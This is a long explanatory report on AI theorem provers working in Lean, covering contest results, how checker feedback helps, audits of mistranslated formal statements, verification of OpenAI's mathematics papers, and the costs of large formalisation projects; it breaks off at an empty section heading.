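Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the first system to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the current goals in Lean, suggests tactics (instructions such as `refine` and `ring`) and estimates how many steps remain. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean, discards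 those that fail and concentrates on the most promising branches. The network loses one point for every tactic, so training favours short proofs.

AlphaProof's network first learned from code, mathematical text and about 300,000 steps from proofs in Mathlib. Reinforcement learning needed far more problems than people had formalised, so a Gemini model translated about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each. In a test on 50 olympiad problems, experts judged only 60% of its translations correct. This did little harm in training, because a mistranslated statement is still a definite claim that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean can still check the result correctly. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and the main training took another 80,000.

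In a contest, a proof of the wrong statement earns nothing. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. For problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof, another Gemini model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. It then trained on hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions. After two to three days per problem, it had proved three of the five, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants had solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. The result is strong evidence that AlphaProof could prove hard statements, but it didn't test whether a machine could translate them.

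### From the 2025 Putnam contest to late 2026

De Moura reports that Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO and Seed-Prover reached silver. Aristotle combines reasoning in ordinary language with a model trained to search for Lean proofs, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

The next common test was the December 2025 Putnam contest, a 12-problem exam for North American undergraduates. The best human score was 110 out of 120, and the median was 2. An official proctor gave the startup Axiom Math the problems for each half of the exam as that half began. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that its system proved eight problems before the exam ended and the other four over the following days.

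Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) later repeated the test in *LEAP*, which presents a Google system that also proved all 12 problems. They gave Aristotle two runs at each problem, and it proved nine. The recorded running times totalled 822 minutes for LEAP, 2,682 for AxiomProver and 3,889 for Numina-Lean-Agent, an open-source system. The three systems use different models, so these times do not show which design is best.

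| System | Test | Proved | Source of the Lean statements, where recorded | Attempts or computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | IMO 2024, without geometry | 3 of 5 | Experts, by hand | 2–3 days per solved problem |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Putnam 2025 | 11 of 12 | Supplied to the system | Up to 40 processor-days per problem, within 9 hours |
| AxiomProver | Putnam 2025 | 12 of 12 | | 43–518 minutes per problem |
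| Numina-Lean-Agent | Putnam 2025 | 12 of 12 | Numina's own team | Budget of up to $1,000 for the hardest problem |
| Aristotle | Putnam 2025 | 9 of 12 | Supplied to the system | Two runs |
| LEAP | Putnam 2025 | 12 of 12 | Supplied to the system | Two runs |
| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | IMO 2026 | 6 of 6 | Axiom | One run, about $8 per problem |

In normal use, researchers give AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language, and it writes both the Lean statement and the proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

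Systems improved quickly on PutnamBench, a collection of 672 earlier Putnam problems that people formalised by hand. AlphaProof proved 56% of a held-out portion, and Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 88% of a slightly smaller version. By 6 January 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had proved 668 of the 672, at about $68 per solved problem. By November, several systems had proved all 672.

The cost fell even faster. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports 670 proofs at an average of $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts. The system uses an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, without further training. Its first attempt proved 85.7% of the problems, and restarts from saved work proved nearly all the rest. The $0.17 is what the model's text would have cost at DeepSeek's off-peak prices. Other researchers calculate costs differently, so the comparison with $68 is rough.

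PutnamBench is now too easy to separate the best systems, and its problems are old enough that models may have seen solutions in training. The 2026 olympiad is better evidence because its problems were new. At least three systems besides h1 proved all six. But a single success per problem is weak evidence of a system's reliability. Joseph Myers, replying in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, a discussion Zhao (2026) opened on Lean's forum, said that many independent attempts at each problem would be more informative, because researchers could then count how often a system finds each kind of solution.

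### What the checker contributes

A checker can pick out the valid proofs from many attempts, and its error messages can help the model repair the invalid ones. Kung and colleagues measured both effects with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 30 olympiad-style problems, which Lean experts had formalised by hand.

| Use of Lean | Success |
|---|---|
| Average single attempt, no feedback | 4.6% of attempts |
| 128 independent attempts, with Lean picking out any valid proof | 20.0% of problems |
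| One attempt, revised up to 20 times after Lean's messages | 36.6% of problems |

Up to 20 revisions with feedback solved more problems than 128 fresh starts, though only 11 compared with 6. Not every model can use the feedback. Goedel-Prover-V2, a smaller model trained specifically to write Lean proofs, solved three problems with 128 fresh starts and two with revisions.

Of Gemini's 3,840 attempts on 30 harder problems, only 0.2%, or about eight, produced valid proofs, and these were all for the same problem. Lean identified them, which shows that a checker without false positives makes a model useful even when nearly everything it writes is wrong.

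The way a system passes Lean's messages to the model also greatly affects how many problems it proves. Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with AxProverBase, which has the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback. Both used Gemini 3 Flash with a limit of $20 per problem. AxProverBase proved 18 of 100 Putnam problems and h1 proved 69. h1 proved 49 without its tools for searching Mathlib, inspecting definitions and testing fragments.

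Persistence explains part of the difference between systems. Of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral exam, Claude Opus 4.8 proved 63 in Claude Code (Anthropic's general coding agent), 73 in Claude Code with h1's Lean tools, and 83 in h1. In Claude Code, the model can give up after a rejection or stop without submitting a proof for validation, whereas h1 automatically starts another round.

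Better messages do not necessarily prevent mistakes. In experiments on cryptographic proofs, *ShannonProver* (2026) found that a more informative display of the proof's state mainly helped the model use less of its budget recovering from wrong moves, rather than make fewer of them. *Compile to Compress* (2026) found that revision with Lean's messages reduced the total amount of text the model had to write, although each prompt was longer. Writing that text takes most of the time. In EUREKA's single-agent runs, the model's own work took 86% of the time and Lean's checks took 9%.

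More computation helps, with sharply diminishing returns. AlphaProof proved 27.9% of its held-out Putnam problems with two minutes on one TPU per problem, 39.4% with 12 hours and 56.1% with 500 days, so doubling the success rate took 360,000 times as much computation.

Moalla and colleagues compared spending a budget on one long attempt with spending it on several shorter ones, using five open problems from Paul Erdős's collection. One long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures, while groups of three attempts needed $202 to do at least as well. With larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates.

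Lean checks whether a step is valid but not whether it is useful. LEAP splits a theorem into lemmas, and Lean confirms that the theorem follows from them. A language model then judges whether the lemmas are any easier to prove. Kung and colleagues removed this review step and reran LEAP on the hardest of the Putnam problems. It failed in all eight runs, whereas the full system had needed two runs to solve the problem. In one failed run, LEAP reduced a theorem through valid steps to the same theorem.

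A proof assistant's verdict also does not show that the formal statement was the intended one. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 formal statements of open problems and allowed it to submit disproofs as well as proofs. It settled eight of the problems. It also disproved the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians have known to be true for two decades. The Lean version lacked a hypothesis, so the disproof was valid but did not apply to the real conjecture.

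### Formal proofs and proofs in ordinary language

The lead between formal and ordinary-language proving has changed more than once. The AI systems at the 2024 IMO wrote formal proofs. By 2025, most wrote in ordinary language, and that December *Seed-Prover 1.5* described a "massive gap" in favour of ordinary-language systems. DeepSeekMath-V2 had come close to a perfect score on the 2024 Putnam contest in ordinary language, while AlphaProof, which works formally, had proved just over half of a set of Putnam problems that were easier on average, using about 500 TPU-days per problem.

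Formal systems caught up with models writing in ordinary language at the 2025 contest. By Axiom's count, which ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* (2025) repeats, AxiomProver's proofs were worth the full 120 points, and the best of the ordinary-language models scored 103. The comparison favours AxiomProver because it finished four of its proofs after the exam, and the eight it finished in time would have earned 80 points.

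The earlier gap came mainly from the difficulty of writing Lean, not from the mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.2% on LEAP's 30 easier problems when it wrote proofs in ordinary language and human experts graded them. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20.0% with 128 attempts at a Lean proof. It still solved 20.0% when Kung and colleagues gave it a correct proof in ordinary language to translate. The same model solved 83.3% within the full LEAP system, without being given a proof.

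*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in university mathematics. A language model drafted the Lean statements, and two experts reviewed each one. Models often chose a promising approach but failed to express it in Lean. Without feedback from Lean, GPT-5.4 proved 10.6% of the statements, and the best specialised prover proved 21.9%. Low scores like these greatly understate what a model can prove with that feedback.

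By late 2026, contest problems no longer showed a gap between ordinary-language and formal proof, but research mathematics still did. Moalla and colleagues tested h1 on 100 formal research problems that people had already solved in ordinary language. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 proved 78 of them in Lean, the best result published by then, and failed to prove the other 22.

Part of the difficulty is that Mathlib lacks many of the definitions needed for research. On a test about random processes, EUREKA proved 97.4% of the problems whose definitions were available, but only 72.3% of those that had to assume properties of objects that Mathlib does not define. Geometry has a similar problem. LEAP proved every algebra and number theory problem in its own test but only two of the 14 in geometry.

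Systems increasingly combine the two methods. Seed-Prover 1.5 and LEAP draft an argument in ordinary language before writing any Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro produced an informal argument and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof in January 2026. Problem #728 was the first Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature. The mathematician Boris Alexeev then ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof. The result existed only as Lean code, so a written account had to follow.

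Valid proofs can be very hard to read. In *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), Axiom's mathematicians say that they and AxiomProver had the same idea for one Putnam problem. The argument takes a couple of paragraphs in words but 2,054 lines in Lean, because every special case needs its own argument. They had to draw the circles themselves to follow AxiomProver's solution to a geometry problem. For a third problem, one of them found a solution that a single picture explains, while AxiomProver's proof is 1,061 lines of bookkeeping about rows and columns.

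## Audits of formal statements: how often they say the wrong thing

The false Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem mentioned earlier comes from Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the blog Xena, and takes only two lines. With a shorter name, it looks like this:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The definition compiles because every symbol has a meaning and a suitable type. But ℕ, Lean's type of natural numbers, includes zero, so the statement is false without the conditions `a ≠ 0`, `b ≠ 0` and `c ≠ 0`. Buzzard expects any mathematician who knows Lean to notice this mistake. Audits of larger collections have found many other mistakes that people and models missed.

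### Kinds of error

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) classified the defects in five published collections of Lean problems. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) examined new translations by language models. The table gives examples from both audits and from Buzzard.

| Kind of error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary case | Fermat's Last Theorem with zero allowed | The statement is false |
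| Missing assumption | A claim that needs *a* ≤ *b*, without that condition | The statement is false |
| Wrong quantifier | "The image of every loop can shrink to a point" becomes "for every loop, some loop can shrink to a point" | The condition always holds |
| Library convention | A set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity, with no requirement that the matrices have inverses | The statement is false |
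| Contradictory assumptions | *N* is the smallest period of a sequence, with 0 counted as a period | Any conclusion follows |
| Weaker claim | An inequality, without the second task of finding when the two sides are equal | The problem is easier |

The loop condition comes from a theorem about when a function *g* has a logarithm. In the textbook, *g* must never be zero and must send every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The Lean condition leaves out the image of the loop, and a loop that stays at one point always satisfies it, so the only remaining requirement is that *g* is never zero. This is not enough, because *g*(*z*) = *z* is never zero on the plane without the point 0 but has no logarithm there.

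Library conventions cause trouble because a function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type. Where ordinary mathematics leaves a result undefined, Lean and Mathlib usually supply zero, so both of these lines compile:

```
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := by simp
example : (2 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := by simp
```

Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore counts as closed under products and inverses, although it does not contain the identity. Three people reviewed this translation and gave it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

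The same conventions can be harmless. In ordinary mathematics, the identity Γ(*s*)Γ(1 − *s*) = π/sin(π*s*) is undefined when *s* is an integer, but in Mathlib both sides are then zero, so it holds for every *s*. Some missing assumptions are harmless too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional, which they mistakenly call essential. The result also holds in infinite dimensions, because the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, gives every subspace a complement.

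Some errors begin as typing mistakes. If a model misspells a variable's name, Lean's `autoImplicit` option may silently treat the misspelling as a new variable, and the file still compiles. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching the option off so that Lean reports an error.

### How often models mistranslate

Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four free university textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra, and had eight systems translate them into Lean. The textbooks contain no Lean code, and a statement can have several faithful translations, so there was no answer key. Zhang and colleagues instead accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

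To test this rule, three reviewers graded Aristotle's translations of a random sample of the statements without seeing the models' grades. The rule agreed with the majority in 54 of 59 cases. Of the 46 translations it accepted, the reviewers considered two unfaithful. It also rejected seven translations that compiled, three of which the reviewers considered faithful.

The table gives results for four systems as percentages of the 227 statements. People reviewed all the GPT-5.2 agent's rejected translations. For the other systems, Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the rejections with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked Claude's conclusions. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the two newest models.

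| System | Compiled | Compiled, but rejected by the judges | Rejected and actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2 | 29.5 | 23.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0 | 12.8 | 1.3 |

The agent could search Mathlib, request a draft from a specialised translation model and revise its work in response to Lean's error messages. It produced 198 translations that compiled, and the reviewers found that 54 of them misstated the source. An expert checked 70 of the accepted translations and found another three that were wrong. These figures suggest that about 30% of the compiled translations were unfaithful.

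Lean's error messages were partly responsible for the translations that compiled but failed the judges. When GPT-5.2 had no other tools, access to the messages raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203. The judges accepted 127 of these, up from 45, and rejected 76, up from 9. A model that revises until the errors disappear may remove them by changing what the theorem means, much as Logic-LM's repairs turned programs that did not run into programs that gave wrong answers. The judges accepted 83% of the translations that took one or two steps and 12% of those that took 19 to 24. Long runs are therefore a useful warning sign, although harder statements probably also take more steps.

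GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did far better without any tools. GPT-5.2, the judge, rejected 54 of their translations, but the review attributed only four of these rejections to translation errors. It attributed 32 to the judge, 11 to faulty textbook statements and seven to both the judge and the textbook. GPT-5.2 gave two essentially identical translations grades of 10 and 2. Lean proved the two statements equivalent in nine pairs of translations that had received different grades.

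As translators improve, a larger share of a judge's rejections will be mistakes unless the judge improves too. Suppose a share *e* of the translations is unfaithful, and the judge rejects a share *f* of the faithful ones and accepts a share *m* of the unfaithful ones. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

*e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*).

If *f* and *m* are both 10% and 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of the rejected translations are wrong. If only 1% of the translations are wrong, that share falls to 8%. For the same reason, a fallible checker's acceptances are unreliable when few answers are right.

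The four confirmed errors give only a lower bound on the newest models' error rate. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed its own translations, and its review had missed about one in six errors in a test against human labels. The textbooks are freely available online, so the models may have seen them in training. Still, the change since GPT-5.2 is too large for these weaknesses to explain.

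### Defects in published test sets

Researchers train and compare provers on published collections of Lean problems, so a defect in one collection can affect many results. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections, 10,318 statements in all. The checks look for suspicious patterns, such as division by a quantity that might be zero, and for values that make a statement false.

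The audits produced 4,833 findings, but this is not a count of errors, because many are only warnings and the same problem can appear in several versions. Proofs that something was wrong accompanied 398 findings, and 199 of those concerned the use of axioms in a single collection, ProverBench.

Automatic checks also miss most unfaithful statements. They proved only five defects in the original version of ProofNet, a standard test set of 371 undergraduate problems released in 2023. *Ground False*, another audit from 2026, compared the ProofNet statements with the problems they were meant to express. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) used its verdicts as labels, which mark 204 of 367 statements, more than half, as incorrect.

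People have repeatedly corrected miniF2F, a collection of 488 contest problems. An early port to Lean 4 had 13 proven defects, a later version of that port had six, and the version Harmonic released had none. In 2025, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh compared the formal statements with the original problems in detail and published two repaired versions, but the automatic checks still proved eight defects in each. Papers often don't specify which version they used, which makes their scores hard to compare.

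Defects can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven defects and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover proved any of the faulty statements, which were unprovable. After correction, one proved three and the other two. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead. The provers scored lower on ProofNet#, a corrected version of ProofNet, because some of its problems were harder than the weakened originals.

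Sometimes the problem being formalised is itself wrong, so even a perfect translation would be false. One ProverBench problem concerns whole-number solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy*. With *u* = *y* − 2*x*, the equation becomes *u*² − 3*x*² = 1, and the correct formula for the solutions starts with *u* + *x*√3. The problem has *x* + *u*√3 instead.

Mei and Douglas found many more defects when experts reviewed statements that their own checks had flagged. In a 400-item version of the set from *Beyond Compilation*, they found defects in 61 items labelled correct, 43 of them in the source text. Among 617 statements from six research projects in Lean, they found 205 defects, 184 of them in the translation, so even formal statements from serious research projects are unreliable as reference answers. Not every mismatch is a mathematical error, because such projects sometimes generalise a result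 on purpose.

### How to find an unfaithful statement

Mei and Douglas developed their checks while formalising the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's online reference on functions such as the gamma and Bessel functions. They combined a direct reading by a language model, translation back into English, numerical calculation, and a search for vacuous proofs. If any of these tests flags a possible problem, the statement stays unverified until someone resolves it.

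In back-translation, one model describes the Lean statement and its definitions in English, and a second model compares the description with the source. The first model sees the code without comments, because a comment such as "the reflection formula for the gamma function" would let it describe the intended theorem instead of the one in the code. Splitting the work also prevents a single model from finding a mismatch and then dismissing it.

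The table compares the combined tests with language models used alone. In LeanScorer, a model grades each part of a statement separately. So many of the DLMF statements are wrong because the test set includes deliberate errors. All figures are percentages.

| Method | DLMF: wrong among accepted | DLMF: correct but flagged | ProofNet: wrong among accepted | ProofNet: correct but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
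| No check | 61.4 | 0 | 55.6 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.0 | 12.1 | 21.4 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7 | 17.6 | 14.8 | 8.0 |
| LeanScorer | 10.8 | 54.4 | 12.6 | 27.6 |
| Combined tests | 4.8 | 45.1 | 9.2 | 14.7 |

The combined tests let through the fewest errors, but they flagged nearly half of the correct DLMF statements. Mei and Douglas accept these false alarms because other agents deal with the simple cases before a person sees the rest. When GPT-5.5 judged 16 DLMF statements at once to save effort, instead of one at a time, the share of wrong statements among those it accepted rose from 15.7% to 22.2%.

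**Numerical tests.** A program picks points in the domain of an equation and calculates both sides. This can expose false statements that look entirely plausible. One textbook exercise considers a function *f* that is differentiable around the unit disk in the complex plane, with *f*(0) ≠ 0. It claims that a single constant *C* satisfies

|1 − Σₖ₌₀ᵐ *f*⁽ᵏ⁾(0)*z*ᵏ / (*k*! *f*(0))| ≤ *C*|*z*|ᵐ⁺¹

for every *m* and every *z* in the disk. For *f*(*z*) = *e*ᶻ and *m* = 1, the left side is |1 − (1 + *z*)| = |*z*|, so the claim becomes |*z*| ≤ *C*|*z*|². No constant can satisfy this as *z* approaches zero. The Lean translation was faithful to the false exercise, and the numerical test was the only method that flagged it. All 41 statements in that collection that had the label "correct" but failed the numerical test turned out to have real defects.

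The test cannot handle most definitions, limits or infinite sums. It also misses errors at isolated points it does not sample, and it cannot detect when a translation covers only part of the intended domain, because the equation still holds on that part.

**Testing for vacuity.** The test replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary proposition and compiles the proof again. If the proof still compiles, the theorem's assumptions probably contradict each other. For example, a proof of `primes_are_odd` that derives a contradiction from the assumptions "*p* is prime" and "*p* = 4" would still compile with any other conclusion in place of "*p* is odd".

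The test caught a subtle error in the Lean version of a statement from the DLMF. The source lists the zeros of the Fresnel integral in one quarter of the complex plane in order of increasing absolute value, but the Lean version assumed that their real parts increase. Such a list would have to begin with the zero whose real part is smallest, but there is none, because some zeros in that quarter have real parts arbitrarily close to 0. The assumptions were therefore contradictory. Every other method accepted the statement, and its proof compiled.

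This test needs a finished proof, and it finds a contradiction only if the proof uses that contradiction. A simpler version, which checks whether a trivial proof works, raises many false alarms because some true statements are trivial. It flagged 23 statements in the *Beyond Compilation* set, and 10 of them were fine.

Proving the DLMF statements has gone faster than checking their meaning. Of the library's 8,833 numbered equations, the project had stated 1,326 in Lean and proved 1,142, but only 641 had passed the checks for faithfulness. At least 501 statements had been proved but not confirmed to match the original equations.

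Another way to check a formal statement is to prove that it and a statement known to be right imply each other. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of accepted translations, where an expert had confirmed one translation in each pair. They proved 113 pairs equivalent in Lean. The other 70 remained undecided, since a failed search for a proof does not show that two statements differ.

For simpler logic, Z3 can usually decide whether two formulas are equivalent. Amrollahi and colleagues applied the round-trip method described earlier to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. A model translated each rule into a formula, back into English and into a formula again, and Z3 compared the first formula with the second in less than a second. On the first pass, the two formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the statute.

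When the formulas differed, the system used a model to look for the first of the three translation steps that had changed the meaning, then redid the work from that step, up to three times. The best combination, GPT-5.2 for translation and Claude Opus 4.6 for finding the faulty step, brought agreement to 91% for traffic rules and 95% for wildlife rules. GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step. It selected the first translation in 83% of rounds on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules, largely because the prompt had told it to examine that step first.

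These percentages measure agreement rather than faithfulness, because the system can make a rule pass by repairing only the second or third step, which leaves the original formula unchanged. In the runs where Claude did all the work, it located the fault in one of these later steps in more than two-thirds of rounds.

A small human check suggests that disagreement is a weak sign of error. One researcher read 25 of Claude's formulas without seeing Z3's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had minor errors. The rules that no repair could fix had features such as exceptions, nested conditions and numerical limits that depend on another variable, all common in contracts and handbooks.

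A prover can expose a faulty statement by refuting it, as h1 did with the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, or by proving it too easily. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Boris Alexeev used ChatGPT and Aristotle to formalise solutions to about ten of Erdős's problems, and the work revealed a missing assumption in the formal statement of Problem 56 and a condition on the wrong variable in that of Problem 480.

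Aristotle proved, without human help, the formal statement of the open Erdős Problem 124, but the statement was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask. Nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. A short proof of a famous open problem is therefore a reason to reread the formal statement. This warning appears only when the misstated version is much easier than the intended one, because if both are hard, the proof will look as impressive as people expect.

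### OpenAI's 722 papers

OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers on 6 October 2026, all written by an unreleased model, and many of them came with Lean code. In response, Buzzard set out the four questions that the Lean and Mathlib communities later applied to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *The Footprint Moved*, published by Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI agents, quotes them in full. Comparator and independent kernels can largely settle whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated and whether it exploits a kernel bug. But someone has to read the Lean statement and the definitions behind it to check that it matches the informal one. The theorem's name is not evidence of a match, because anyone can write a complicated statement, call it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out. Artificial Wasteland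 applied the questions to its own 26 Lean files and found that 13 sentences on the site claimed more than the files proved, although six kernels had accepted every file.

It is hard to establish how many of OpenAI's papers had Lean code. Buzzard puts the share at around 45%, or about 325 papers, but also refers to 290 theorems with code, which would be 40% if each came from a different paper. *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) counted 162 verified manuscripts two days after the release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted problems instead of papers and reported complete Lean proofs for 42% of 372, or about 156.

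Part of the difference comes from the units used. The repository groups related papers into families, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of it, marks Lean code by family rather than by paper. The date also matters, because OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formalisations over time. Code that accompanies a paper also does not necessarily prove its main result in full.

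Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard still considers an impressive result. A reader posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis also does not state that paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard has the impression that it released some formalisations before they were finished.

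The 13% is therefore a rate of incomplete coverage, and the mistranslation rate for the release is unknown. In November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet systematically compared the statements with the papers, although he had no reason to expect the comparisons to fail. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none had Lean code.

OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, published in December, raises the same question of coverage. The conjecture is that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to the standard sphere in the sense of calculus. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The accompanying papers state that there are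 infinitely many, but the Lean theorem covers only the one.

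## Case reports: what large formalisations cost

Formalisation involves several kinds of work, and AI has reduced some of them much more than others. Someone has to choose the definitions, build any theory the library lacks, state the theorem, fill in the steps that people leave out of written proofs, run the checker, and keep the code working when the proof assistant changes. Reports on large projects usually give one total for all of this, so projects with similar totals may have involved quite different work.

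### Definitions and missing theory

*Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) uses Pythagoras's theorem to show how much must exist before anyone can state a theorem. Someone formalising it first needs points, relations such as "on the same side of this line", and axioms for them. They then need definitions of angles and triangles, followed by notation, lemmas and proof tools, before they can state and prove the theorem.

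Mathlib supplies these layers for most undergraduate mathematics, so a formalisation that uses it appears to take less work than it does. Where the library has a gap, formalising the missing theory can take more work than formalising the theorem itself. The Liquid Tensor Experiment took a year and a half to formalise a theorem of Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze. According to Min and colleagues, the team had to formalise large parts of a new subject, condensed mathematics, before they could state the theorem.

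In hardware design, by contrast, engineers have mature programs that search for proofs automatically, so Min and colleagues regard writing the specification as the bottleneck.

### Why an "obvious" step takes many lines

Accounts of Fermat's Last Theorem often begin by remarking that it is enough to consider the exponent 4 and exponents that are odd primes. The reason is short. If *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* and *n* = *mp*, then *aᵐ*, *bᵐ* and *cᵐ* solve the equation with exponent *p*. A mathematician sees this at a glance, but Lean needs the following:

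```
theorem smaller_exponent (n m p a b c : ℕ) (hn : n = m * p)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (h : a^n + b^n = c^n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
      x^p + y^p = z^p := by
  refine ⟨a^m, b^m, c^m, pow_pos ha m, pow_pos hb m,
    pow_pos hc m, ?_⟩
  rw [← pow_mul, ← pow_mul, ← pow_mul, ← hn]
  exact h
```

The `refine` instruction names the new solution and proves that its three numbers are positive. A person would hardly mention positivity, but without that requirement the theorem would allow zeros, which is the mistake in Buzzard's false version of Fermat's theorem. The `rw` line turns (*aᵐ*)*ᵖ* into *aᵐᵖ*, does the same for *b* and *c*, and replaces *mp* with *n*, which leaves the original equation.

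These nine lines cover only half of the remark. The other half is that every *n* above 2 is divisible by 4 or by an odd prime. If no odd prime divides *n*, then *n* is a power of 2, and every power of 2 above 2 is a multiple of 4. Mathlib already contains this fact. Without such a library, an author would also have to prove it, starting with the existence of prime factors.

Some steps expand much more. Lean can't check an appeal to a picture or to "the other cases are similar", so the author has to write out every case. For example, AxiomProver's proof of a short Putnam argument is 2,054 lines long.

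The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal text divided by the length of the informal text it formalises. Freek Wiedijk, who introduced the term, compresses both files before comparing their sizes, to reduce the effect of long names and verbose notation. Around 2000 he measured the factor for texts in several proof assistants, including a 1970s formalisation of Edmund Landau's textbook on the foundations of arithmetic, and found values of about four.

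The factor of four measures length, which is a poor guide to effort. Wiedijk also estimated that an experienced person needed about a week to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. Most of that time went into working out which steps were missing, what the facts they required were called in the library, and how to make the definitions fit together.

### Kepler and seL4

The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales published a plan for a proof in 1994 and completed the proof with Samuel Ferguson in 1998. It ran to about 300 pages and relied on large computer calculations. A panel of 12 referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales then set out to have a computer check the proof.

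The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, written mostly in the proof assistant HOL Light, took from 2003 to 2014. Hales puts the effort at about 20 work-years and the length at about 500,000 lines, which is 25,000 lines per work-year, or about 100 per working day. Running the checker also took substantial computing time, including about 5,000 processor-hours for one part of the proof, a set of inequalities.

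The best-known example in software is seL4, an operating-system kernel. This kind of kernel, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant, is the innermost part of the system and controls access to memory and the processor. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof in Isabelle/HOL that seL4's 8,700 lines of C code satisfy an abstract specification. The proof has about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C.

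Designing and writing the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. About nine of those went into tools, libraries and general methods, and 11 into proofs about seL4 itself. The abstract specification took about four person-months. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for another kernel to take six person-years, because they could reuse the tools.

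Other projects were on the same scale. Min and colleagues report that formalising the four-colour theorem took five years and formalising the odd order theorem, a result about finite groups, took six. Projects like these gave formalisation its reputation for being slower than doing the mathematics itself.

### The first large AI formalisations

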